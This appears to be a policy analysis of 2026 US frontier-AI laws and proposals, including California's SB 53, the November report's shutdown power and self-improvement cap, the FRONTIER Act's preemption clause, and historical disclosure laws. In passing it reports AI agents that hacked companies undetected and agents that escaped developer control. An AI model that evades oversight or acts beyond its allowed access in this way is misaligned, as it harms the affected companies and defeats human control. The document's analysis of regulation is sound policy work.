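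The standards were the more ambitious part of SB 813. Under the version before the Assembly committee on 1 July, a state commission would have published two for any type of AI system. The minimum standard would have tested whether a system met state law, and the advanced standard whether it went well beyond what the law required. The criteria for the advanced standard included whether a system had reached a level of risk appropriate to its purpose, its likely misuse and the severity of possible harm. A company would not have been liable merely for falling short. The work has since passed to the Government Operations Agency, which must publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 under Newsom's September order.

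Illinois requires a check that developers follow rules they wrote themselves. California is preparing public criteria and qualified people to apply them, but developers don't have to use either. A law that combined the two approaches would have most of what a safety mandate needs, but regulators would still need the power to refuse approval.

### Newsom's order

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom reopened SB 53 itself. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He added that these revelations had led company leaders, among others, to invite stricter regulation. He gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on whether the state could and should:

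- place verification organizations inside every large developer's labs for periodic audits;
- have outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already produce;
- require a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down, and have a verification organization keep checking that it works;
- widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control of the kind seen that summer.

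### What the November report proposes

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, went beyond these questions. It is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later.

Newsom had asked about having outsiders verify companies' documents against standards that a verification organization judged adequate. The Governor of California explained that under the agency's proposal, the state would set baseline standards and companies would need independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The press release applies the standards to "all AI companies", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, describes duties for major developers of advanced models. Covering all companies would address Newsom's 2024 objection that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, but constantly testing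 every small company would cost a great deal and probably find little.

Licensed verification organizations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. They would have a good deal of power over how strict the tests are. If a standard required a model to resist attempts to get help with weapons, the organization would decide whether to make 50 attempts or 5,000, and whether amateurs or experts should make them. A developer that picks its own verifier would have a reason to pick a lenient one. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. CalMatters reported that the agency's advisers want the state to be able to revoke licences, and want it to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself.

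They would also pay for CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster, with a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. One drawback is that a company that bought more testing than the law required would pay more into the fund.

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more types of incidents would have to be reported. Whistleblower protection would also cover contractors and former employees.

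The emergency power has received the most attention. State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and they would have to lift the order when the danger passed. Cal OES would investigate afterwards.

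Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge before a shutdown, whereas under this proposal the developer must go to court. The state still bears the burden of proof and must have compelling evidence before it orders a shutdown. Such an order works only while the developer controls every copy of the model. Once a company has published a model's weights, or someone has stolen them, it cannot shut down the copies that others hold.

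The last major proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors. The state could cap it, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development. Officials would need this information to enforce a cap. The cap's effect would depend heavily on how the law defines recursive self-improvement. The governor's office describes a model that designs its successor "without human input", and a company could escape a cap worded that way by keeping one engineer in the process. CalMatters describes broader limits on using AI to design AI, which could apply to ordinary work at every large developer.

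The report is not binding. Legislators could not introduce bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, so its proposals had no statutory text in early December. Newsom leaves office in January, and Senator Wiener is leaving for Congress. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His statement, as CalMatters quoted it, covers the emergency power and the reporting changes but not state-set standards or testing before release, the parts that would bring California closest to a mandate.

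### New York's talk of going further

New York's final RAISE Act dropped the original bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowered the maximum fine. On 21 September 2026 a reporter asked Governor Hochul whether she regretted the changes. She did not answer directly, but said that the law could be stronger and that the state could act in the next session, according to *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」* in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper.

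The same day, Governor Hochul suggested that New York might need a kill switch for AI, following California's lead (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). In November she promised that AI regulation would be a key topic of her State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

World Journal reported in September that State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, had two bills in committee. One would require an independent third party to review each large developer every year, as Illinois does. The other would have the state set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks, whereas Illinois lets companies set their own. Together, the bills would come close to the testing half of California's November proposals, but without the emergency power.

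### Whether any of these is a safety mandate

The table compares these measures with the vetoed SB 1047.

| Law or proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | The legislature, in general terms | The developer, then a yearly outside auditor | A court, at the Attorney General's request | The state |
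| SB 53 (2025) | Each large developer | No required outside checker | No state official | The state |
| New York's RAISE Act (duties from 2027) | Each large developer | A state office that receives reports | No state official | The state |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Each large developer | An outside auditor, yearly from 2028 | No state official | The state |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | A state agency | A recognised body, if the developer hires one | No state official | Nobody, because the check is voluntary |
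| Gounardes's New York bills | The state, as a minimum for frameworks | An independent reviewer, yearly | No such power reported | Not yet clear |
| California's November 2026 report | The state | Licensed verification organizations | State officials, in an emergency | The state for a shutdown; open for a release |

None of the enacted laws requires developers to show that their models are safe before releasing them.

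The November report could lead to a mandate, depending on what a bill does about a failed test. Suppose California set the 5 percent limit from the Corvane example, and a licensed checker got the same inconclusive result of 2 in 50. If the law only required testing, the checker would send its findings to the state and Corvane could release the model, but if the law required a pass, Corvane would have to wait. Published accounts of the report describe required testing and verification but no approval step. The shutdown power wouldn't stop the release either, because 2 successes in 50 attempts is far from compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

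Someone who opposes a mandate could accept most of the report, as long as testing stayed separate from permission to release a model. A reformer who wants a mandate should pay more attention to whether a bill links the two than to its kill switch.

### What companies now accept

If the transition view is right, companies that get used to disclosure should resist the next law less. The largest developers have become more supportive of stricter state rules. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill, including its audits, and in September they said they would commit to third-party monitoring.

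Anthropic had been moving this way for longer. In 2024 it expected the law to eventually require some form of outside testing for widely deployed models, but thought it "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". By June 2026 it wanted mandatory testing and a power to block releases. When the November report came out, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the progress on independent evaluation. In 2025 Cuéllar had co-led the expert group whose report shaped SB 53 and recommended starting with evidence and disclosure.

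It is hard to tell how much of this came from complying with disclosure laws. OpenAI made its request only a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when it had an obvious reason to look cooperative, and it would also have benefited from a rule that made competitors report their models' escapes. Both companies backed the Illinois audits about five months after SB 53 took effect, so compliance had little time to change anyone's mind. Anthropic had supported SB 53 before it passed.

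Trade associations have changed their positions less. Several opposed SB 813 in the summer of 2026, although it did not require developers to hire anyone. They represent many firms besides the frontier developers, and some of those firms would face the costs of a broad AI standard without the safety budgets that Anthropic and OpenAI have. If legislators write the November proposals to cover all AI companies, the fight over them will probably resemble the one over SB 1047.

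A company's support for audits is also weak evidence that it would support an outside limit. A company gives up some privacy and money when it lets auditors check its own promises, but it loses control of its release dates if it agrees to a standard that officials can use to keep a product off the market. Anthropic has accepted a version of such a standard, but OpenAI's support for Illinois's audits doesn't show that OpenAI would.

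### What caused the step up

New York gives the clearest evidence against the idea that disclosures and new expertise were responsible. When Governor Hochul raised the idea of a kill switch on 21 September, developers did not yet owe the state any reports under the RAISE Act, her disclosure law. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that on the same day she announced the first full-time hire at the office that will run the law. Staff from the Department of Financial Services were already helping, but they had no company filings to learn from.

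The summer's incidents explain her timing and Newsom's much better. Newsom named them in his order as reasons to act and did not mention any finding from an SB 53 report. CalMatters attributed his change of mind to growing public alarm. He also had political reasons, since he is widely expected to run for president, and both he and Hochul contrasted their plans with President Trump's refusal to regulate.

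Incidents can't explain everything, though, because legislators in Illinois and California were already working on outside checks before the Hugging Face breach. Illinois passed its audit requirement in late May, about seven weeks before the breach. The California Senate had approved SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 before July, and Bauer-Kahan had introduced AB 1405 in 2025. The breach may have helped in the final weeks, since AB 1405 was still waiting in the Senate Appropriations Committee on 1 July.

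They were mostly working with old ideas. The table sets the main November proposals beside their earlier versions in California.

| November 2026 proposal | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | SB 1047 required it before training |
| Outside checks of developers | Yearly audits in SB 1047 and in a draft of SB 53 |
| State-set standards | SB 1047's board would have issued guidance and auditing standards |
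| Incident reports within 48 hours | 72 hours under SB 1047 |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | A draft of SB 53 |
| Officials able to stop a model | SB 1047, through a court |
| Caps on AI that designs AI | None in either bill |

Wiener noticed this as well, telling CalMatters in September that he was glad the framework he "laid out in 2024" was still guiding policy. Only the cap on self-improvement looks new, and it responds to a concern that companies had raised publicly. The ideas behind the other proposals did not come from SB 53, though a year under the law may have improved their details.

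The disclosure law did help in a more modest way. Two of Newsom's four questions concerned duties that SB 53 had already created, so officials could propose to verify an existing framework or widen an existing definition instead of designing new ones. Illinois copied most of its text from California and only had to add audits. SB 53 also gave reformers a specific fault to fix when Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported. Under the transition view, stricter rules should follow because disclosure works, but in California the pressure came largely from a case in which it had not worked. This is closer to the Reason Foundation's warning that legislators might reach for heavier tools.

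The two governors now talking about shutdown powers both signed disclosure laws first, but this is weak evidence for the transition view. Both states' legislatures had passed stricter bills before either state had a disclosure law. The governors held those bills back, then changed their minds after agents escaped. Disclosure laws may be more common in states where stricter laws were already likely.

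This also counts against the entrenchment view, at least in its strong form. If a weak law settled the matter, Newsom and Hochul could have responded to the summer's alarm by pointing to the laws they had signed. Newsom praised SB 53 in his order, but then used it as the starting point for changes. Neither view is yet supported by a result, since no state has amended its own disclosure law to make developers prove more.

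The filings could matter more in 2027. New York's office must include any changes it recommends to the RAISE Act in its yearly report. Lawmakers in New York and California may be debating stricter bills when the first official reports arrive, and researchers looking for evidence that disclosure influenced the outcome can check whether the bill analyses cite those reports.

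## Federal preemption and whether states can go further

California and New York can pass stricter laws in 2027 only if Congress leaves them the power to do so. Through preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject. Suppose a federal law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California could still require a report within 48 hours if the federal law set a minimum standard (a floor), but not if it set a maximum (a ceiling).

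The entrenchment view holds that a weak rule can block a stricter one. A federal ceiling is the strongest way this could happen, because it makes stricter state laws unenforceable. Other ways, such as reassuring voters, only make those laws less likely.

### Attempts to override state laws

The campaign for preemption began before SB 53, so disclosure laws didn't cause it, though they later became a target. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California enacted SB 53 three months later.

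President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat federal law as already overriding some state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

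Federal pressure may lead states to weaken their AI laws even without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which was not a frontier law. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with one based on notices, and EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, but Colorado moved from requirements towards disclosure, the opposite of what the transition view predicts.

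The White House lobbied against a disclosure bill in Utah. HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety plans, including child protection plans for popular chatbots, and report safety incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader, calling the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

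HB 286 had similar thresholds and main duties to SB 53, so the administration opposed a disclosure law, not a requirement that developers show their models are safe. Developers that accept disclosure in the hope of avoiding stricter rules can't assume the federal government will accept that compromise.

In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and argued that states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. It made an exception for general child protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

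In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Their discussion draft would have frozen state laws on the development of models. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), both the freeze and the federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

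DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the freeze could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something* (July 2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much state law. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Fiefia, one of the signers, later said that three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

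If a mandate loses 10 percent of its value for each year of delay, as assumed earlier, a three-year freeze would make a state that was ready to act lose about 27 percent of the benefit, though a state that was going to wait anyway would lose nothing.

### Whether SB 53 would do as the national rule

The simplest federal bill would copy SB 53 and bar states from adding to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against this approach before any of the 2026 bills appeared. It objected partly because SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a danger. A developer could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and leave the model unchanged, unless its own framework committed it to act. The group also expects the state to catch only egregious violations, because the state would learn of them mainly from journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

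The state learned of the Hugging Face breach from public posts, which supports this second complaint. If a national version of SB 53 had barred states from going further, Illinois could not have required audits.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a different kind of bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It keeps SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations and much of its structure, but adds to all four areas where the group considers SB 53 deficient.

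| Area | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | No required outside check | A yearly audit of large developers against their own frameworks; continuing assessment of very large ones by a licensed verification organization |
| Standards | Each large developer writes its own | Minimum requirements for frameworks, set by a new Commerce Department official |
| Updating | Yearly advice to the legislature on definitions | Yearly review of the minimum requirements; the official may raise the size thresholds but not lower them |
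| Emergency response | No power to stop a model | The Commerce Secretary may suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |

The bill also widens the definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, and developers have 72 hours to report it. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified, and so might the escapes by OpenAI's agents in May and June.

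"Very large" developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verification organization would judge whether each one keeps risk at an acceptable level and report at least every six months. The bill treats risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. This is a lenient test for rare disasters. If 100,000 deaths cause $500 billion in damages, as in the earlier example, a model with $1 billion in expected benefits would pass unless its chance of contributing to such a disaster reached 1 in 500, a much higher limit than most people would want.

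The emergency power is stronger in one respect than the one California's advisers proposed in November. A developer could ask a court to lift a provisional order only if it had a constitutional claim. The order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

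Even with these powers, the FRONTIER Act is not a safety mandate, because a developer could release a model without anyone's approval and the government would have to justify stopping it. But the bill would require more of developers than any state law now in force, so reformers would lose less from a federal ceiling at this level than from one at the level of SB 53.

### What section 9 would take from the states

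Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. This restriction has no expiry date, unlike the freeze in the June draft.

Suppose Congress enacts the bill as introduced in early 2027. Later that year, California passes a law requiring the yearly outside audits that legislators dropped from SB 53. The law imposes an obligation on developers in the second area, and it is new, so section 9(b) applies unless one of four exceptions does:

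- The first protects general laws, but only if they do not target AI developers, which this one does.
- The second protects rules for people and companies that use AI systems.
- The third protects rules for the safety of minors.
- The fourth lets a state set conditions for the AI that it buys. California could require audits of companies that sell AI to its agencies, but a developer could avoid them by not selling to the state.

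California therefore couldn't enforce the audit law. Developers would still have to undergo a federal audit with much the same content, but California would lose the power to make the audit stricter, for instance by requiring auditors to test safeguards against a limit set by the state.

If California passed the audit law before Congress acted, the answer would be less certain because the bill doesn't define "new". SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the audits in Illinois would survive if the word means later than the federal act, but could be preempted if it means additional to the federal duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) described the clause as "aimed at" those three laws, which suggests the second meaning. But a court wouldn't have to follow a sponsor's summary, and companies and states would probably spend years arguing over the word.

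Trahan changed her position in a summary dated 19 November, which describes "floor preemption". This would let state laws stand if they protected people more than the federal law did. She has not released the full text. Under this version, the California audit law could survive only if its audit were stricter than the federal one. An audit that checked whether a company had followed its own framework would add little, and a court might not consider it more protective. An audit that tested Corvane's safeguards against the 5 percent limit in the earlier example would be stricter, because the federal audit has no such limit.

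State and federal laws would be hard to compare if each were stricter in some respects. For example, a state might audit developers once a year against a demanding standard, while the federal scheme assessed very large developers every six months against a looser one. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the two laws clause by clause or as a whole, and Broadband Breakfast asks who that should be.

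The same clause would affect the other proposals California's advisers made in November. The last column is a forecast because nobody outside Trahan's office has seen the new wording.

| California proposal | Section 9(b) as introduced | A federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by licensed bodies against state standards | Barred | Likely to survive if the standards are stricter |
| Incident reports within 48 hours | Barred | Likely to survive, since the federal limit is 72 hours |
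| Approval before release, if a bill added it | Barred | Likely to survive, since the federal bill has no approval step |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Not in the three areas, but a court might find a conflict with the federal power | Uncertain for the same reason |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Outside the three areas | Likely to survive |
| Cap on AI that designs AI | Cap outside the three areas; disclosure of computing power probably barred | Likely to survive |

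The row on approval matters most for the three views. The second area expressly includes any requirement that a developer get approval or certification before releasing a model. As introduced, the bill would therefore bar states from adopting a safety mandate and would not create a federal one.

On a literal reading of the federal bill, states could still pass a rule like SB 1047's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, because such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or reporting requirement. A state could enforce the ban in court, but it would have to prove its case with little power to demand evidence beforehand. The bill does let state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal incident reports.

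Section 9 also reaches further than the federal duties that would replace state law. Those duties begin at 10^26 operations, but the ban on state rules covers obligations on anyone who builds an AI model. A state that shared Newsom's worry about smaller models couldn't require their developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, even though no federal rule would require it. The gap would probably widen as training becomes more efficient, because the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it.

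How much a ceiling would lock in a weak rule would also depend on who runs the Commerce Department. Under the bill, its officials must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but they could set them low. They may issue emergency orders but don't have to. A state could make up for a lenient administration if the federal rules were a floor, but under a ceiling it would have to wait for the next administration.

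### The case for a single rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues that fifty sets of AI rules would be expensive. Its chief economist estimated in 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Those bills cover AI in general, and only California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for frontier developers.

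Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gave a better argument at a panel on 1 December. He pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it, so a company can't easily satisfy both. He added that differing definitions create uncertainty, that the costs fall hardest on smaller businesses, and that some services might leave a state. But the FRONTIER Act would leave state rules for minors in place, so it wouldn't solve the problem in his example.

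Frontier disclosure laws rarely conflict in this way. A developer that reports every incident within 48 hours also meets a deadline of 72 hours or 15 days, and it can publish one framework that covers every state's requirements. State testing standards would be a heavier burden. If ten states each required their own licensed bodies to test the same safeguards, a developer would pay for ten tests and might have to delay a release until the slowest one finished. The industry's case is therefore stronger against the kind of testing law that would follow disclosure laws than against disclosure laws themselves.

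Congress could reduce the burden without capping state requirements, for instance by letting a developer that passed a strict federal test use the result in every state. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, and let courts settle any direct conflicts. If the federal rule were that strong, few states would have a reason to add to it.

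A low federal floor would give industry much less than a ceiling would, because developers could still face a different testing regime in each state on top of the federal duties. Companies might therefore offer little in return for it. Bargaining over a ceiling lets reformers ask for something in exchange, and the FRONTIER Act paired audits and an emergency power with uniform rules for companies.

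### September's proposals and November's election

A Senate draft reported in September, after the Hugging Face breach, would have given developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have preempted state law. That kind of preemption wouldn't limit regulation to disclosure, because the federal rule would be much stricter. Another bill considered after the breach would have given the federal government access to models before release, but it failed to advance.

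On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't override state laws. But people could still use it to argue that states don't need to act, much as critics feared would happen with SB 53.

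In November voters elected Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan might advance her rewritten bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Besides the floor, the new version would require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

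These majorities make a floor more likely to pass the House than a ceiling, but they are too small to enact a floor on their own. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Trump administration has asked for a ceiling instead. H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. At the December panel, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, Butler didn't expect one, and Schruers expected only some movement.

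Federal preemption proposals have tended to restrict states less over time. The 2025 moratorium covered state AI laws in general, the June draft covered laws on the development of models, the July bill covered three subjects, and Trahan's November summary covers only weaker laws. The July bill departs from this trend in that its limits on states would have been permanent. The trend is evidence against a strong form of the entrenchment view, in which disclosure laws lead smoothly to a national ceiling. But the trend has depended on elections and opposition from state lawmakers, and a later Congress could reverse it.

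For now, states can still go further. Fiefia, who won a seat in the Utah Senate, plans to bring his bill back in the coming session, and Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar Utah from requiring them. If federal law instead set only a minimum standard, Utah could still require strict audits, but the federal 72-hour reporting deadline would override the 15-day deadline in the original HB 286.

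## Disclosure laws in other industries and what followed them

SB 53 is too new to show what disclosure laws usually lead to, but other American industries have worked under such laws for decades. Lawmakers have made companies disclose information about drugs, cigarettes, securities, toxic chemicals and stolen personal data. Stricter rules followed in every case except securities, where the stricter rules came first and Congress later cut them back. Among these industries, only makers of drugs and cigarettes now need approval before they sell a new product. Drug makers came under that requirement 32 years after their disclosure law, and cigarette makers after 44 years.

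### Drugs

The Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded drugs. Labels had to be truthful and name a few dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol, opium and cocaine. But companies could sell medicines without testing them, and safety "wasn't part of the equation", according to the toxicologist Paul Wax in The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

Agres's *100 Years* lists a 1912 amendment that banned false claims about what a medicine could cure. But the government had to prove that the seller meant to defraud, so the ban did little against sellers who could say they believed their useless product worked. SB 53 has a similar but narrower gap, because it exempts misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

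By 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a new law. To show why, its officials assembled an exhibit of products that were legal under the old one, including a worthless diabetes cure, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. According to *Part II* of the agency's own history, a reporter called the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors". The transition view predicts this behaviour, since officials had learned from running a weak law what a stronger one needed to cover. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, the libertarian magazine Reason's review of a history of the agency, is more critical and describes officials who exploited openings to expand their influence.

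Despite the exhibit, a bill introduced in 1933 stalled in Congress. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug, without testing the solvent, a toxic relative of antifreeze. The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none.

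Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. According to the FDA, public outcry both pushed the bill through and changed what it required of drug makers. The agency lists factory inspections and control of advertising among the changes it had already wanted, but not approval before sale.

The FDA says that from 1938 a manufacturer had to prove a drug safe before selling it, but the U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) wrote that Congress shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers only in 1962. The accounts differ because the 1938 law required a company to send the FDA its safety studies, but let it start selling after 60 days unless the FDA had found the drug unsafe and rejected it. Corvane, the invented AI company from the earlier example, had an inconclusive result of 2 successful attacks in 50. It could release its model on day 61 under the 1938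 rule unless an official had found the model unsafe, but under the 1962 rule it would have to wait until its evidence was good enough.

The 1962 change also followed a disaster. The sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects in Europe and Australia. It never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for more evidence. Congress then required drug makers to show that their products were effective as well as safe. The FDA's skill clearly mattered, but its reviewers had developed it by judging safety applications under the 1938 law, a task the 1906 law had not given them.

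Congress left room for state law throughout. The 1962 amendments overrode it only where there was a "direct and positive conflict", and injured patients continued to sue. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an antinausea drug whose label the FDA had approved. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that the approved label set both the minimum and the maximum warning required, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. At least 20 similar amputations had occurred, yet the trial judge found no evidence that the FDA or Wyeth had given the method of injection more than passing attention. A safety mandate for AI would probably have the same problem, because a regulator can approve a model without having examined the danger that later matters.

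### Cigarettes

In 1964 the US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission wanted cigarette packs to state that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*. Congress required a milder warning, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". It also banned requirements for any other health statement on packs and, for four years, requirements for warnings in advertisements.

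One stated purpose of the 1965 cigarette labeling law was to protect commerce from "diverse, non-uniform, and confusing" rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009). Technology trade groups now make the same argument for a single set of AI rules.

The law's review process was in one way better than SB 53's. According to the CDC, the federal public health agency, the FTC had to report to Congress every year on how well the labels worked and recommend legislation. California's yearly review covers only which models and companies its law reaches. But the FTC's advice didn't bind Congress. In May 1969, shortly before the ban on advertising warnings expired, the commission proposed a warning for advertisements. Congress strengthened the warning on the pack, extended the ban on the commission to June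 1971, and stopped states from imposing any requirement on cigarette advertising "based on smoking and health". A temporary federal freeze on state AI laws could also be extended instead of lapsing on schedule.

The limit on states remained in force in 2001, when the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules that banned outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. States could still ban sales to minors and restrict smoking in public places. Smokers could sue companies for fraud, but after a 1992 ruling they could not claim that advertisements published since the 1969 law should have carried stronger warnings.

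Congress began regulating cigarettes themselves in 2009, when it gave the FDA authority over how companies make and market them and required approval for new tobacco products. The law also returned some power to the states, which may restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising but not its content (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. § 1334 (Preemption)*).

The tobacco episode is the best historical support for the entrenchment view. Friedman wrote on the History channel's website that legislative preemption became the industry's overall strategy. The historian Allan Brandt told him that the early rules were "very weak", but also thought they proved the political system could regulate a powerful industry.

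The 1965 cigarette law is only partly comparable to SB 53. It made companies print one fixed sentence and let them keep their own research secret. SB 53 makes developers publish their own risk assessments, so it could produce evidence that the cigarette label could not. The cigarette law's limit on states did the most to block stricter rules. SB 53 overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if those rules were adopted in 2025 or later, but a state law can't stop other states or Congress from going further.

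### Securities

States regulated securities before the federal government did, and more strictly. Kansas passed a broad law in 1911 that made companies register the shares they wanted to sell, and 47 of the 48 states had securities laws by 1933 (Campbell, 2016, *The Role of Blue Sky Laws After NSMIA and the JOBS Act*). Most used merit review, which let officials refuse an offering that didn't meet certain standards. The traditional test was whether the offering was "fair, just and equitable" (Warren, *Reflections on Dual Regulation of Securities*).

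After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress based the Securities Act of 1933 on disclosure instead. A merit state could refuse a share sale in which the promoter kept 30 percent of the money as commission, but the 1933 Act let the promoter go ahead after telling investors about the commission. Congress left the state laws in force, so a company that sold shares nationally had to satisfy both systems.

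That lasted until 1996, when Congress barred states from reviewing most large offerings, including all shares listed on the main stock exchanges. Denos (1997) records in *Blue and Gray Skies* that the House passed the law by 407 votes to 8 and the Senate by unanimous consent. No disaster prompted the law, and Warren, who opposed it, complained that there had been virtually no debate. But he notes that 46 states had already exempted exchange-listed shares from registration, so Congress was partly confirming the states' own choice.

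Scholars disagree about whether this was a loss. Campbell argues that state registration kept money from its best use, especially for small businesses, and he wants Congress to abolish it. Merit review could keep out good investments. In 1980, for example, Massachusetts regulators at first barred the sale of Apple's shares in the state because they thought the price was too high. Warren, by contrast, argued that the two systems together had built the confidence that American markets depended on. Neither account measures what investors gained or lost.

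The case also bears on whether states can coordinate without federal preemption. Most states let a company submit its federal filing, and the state registration took effect at the same time as the federal one. About 43 states also adopted a simplified scheme for small companies, but Campbell found only three coordinated filings in 2012, five in 2013 and one in 2014. Some duties also fell on the wrong companies. Campbell observed in an earlier article that after 1996 state securities law affected almost only small businesses, because Congress had exempted the large ones.

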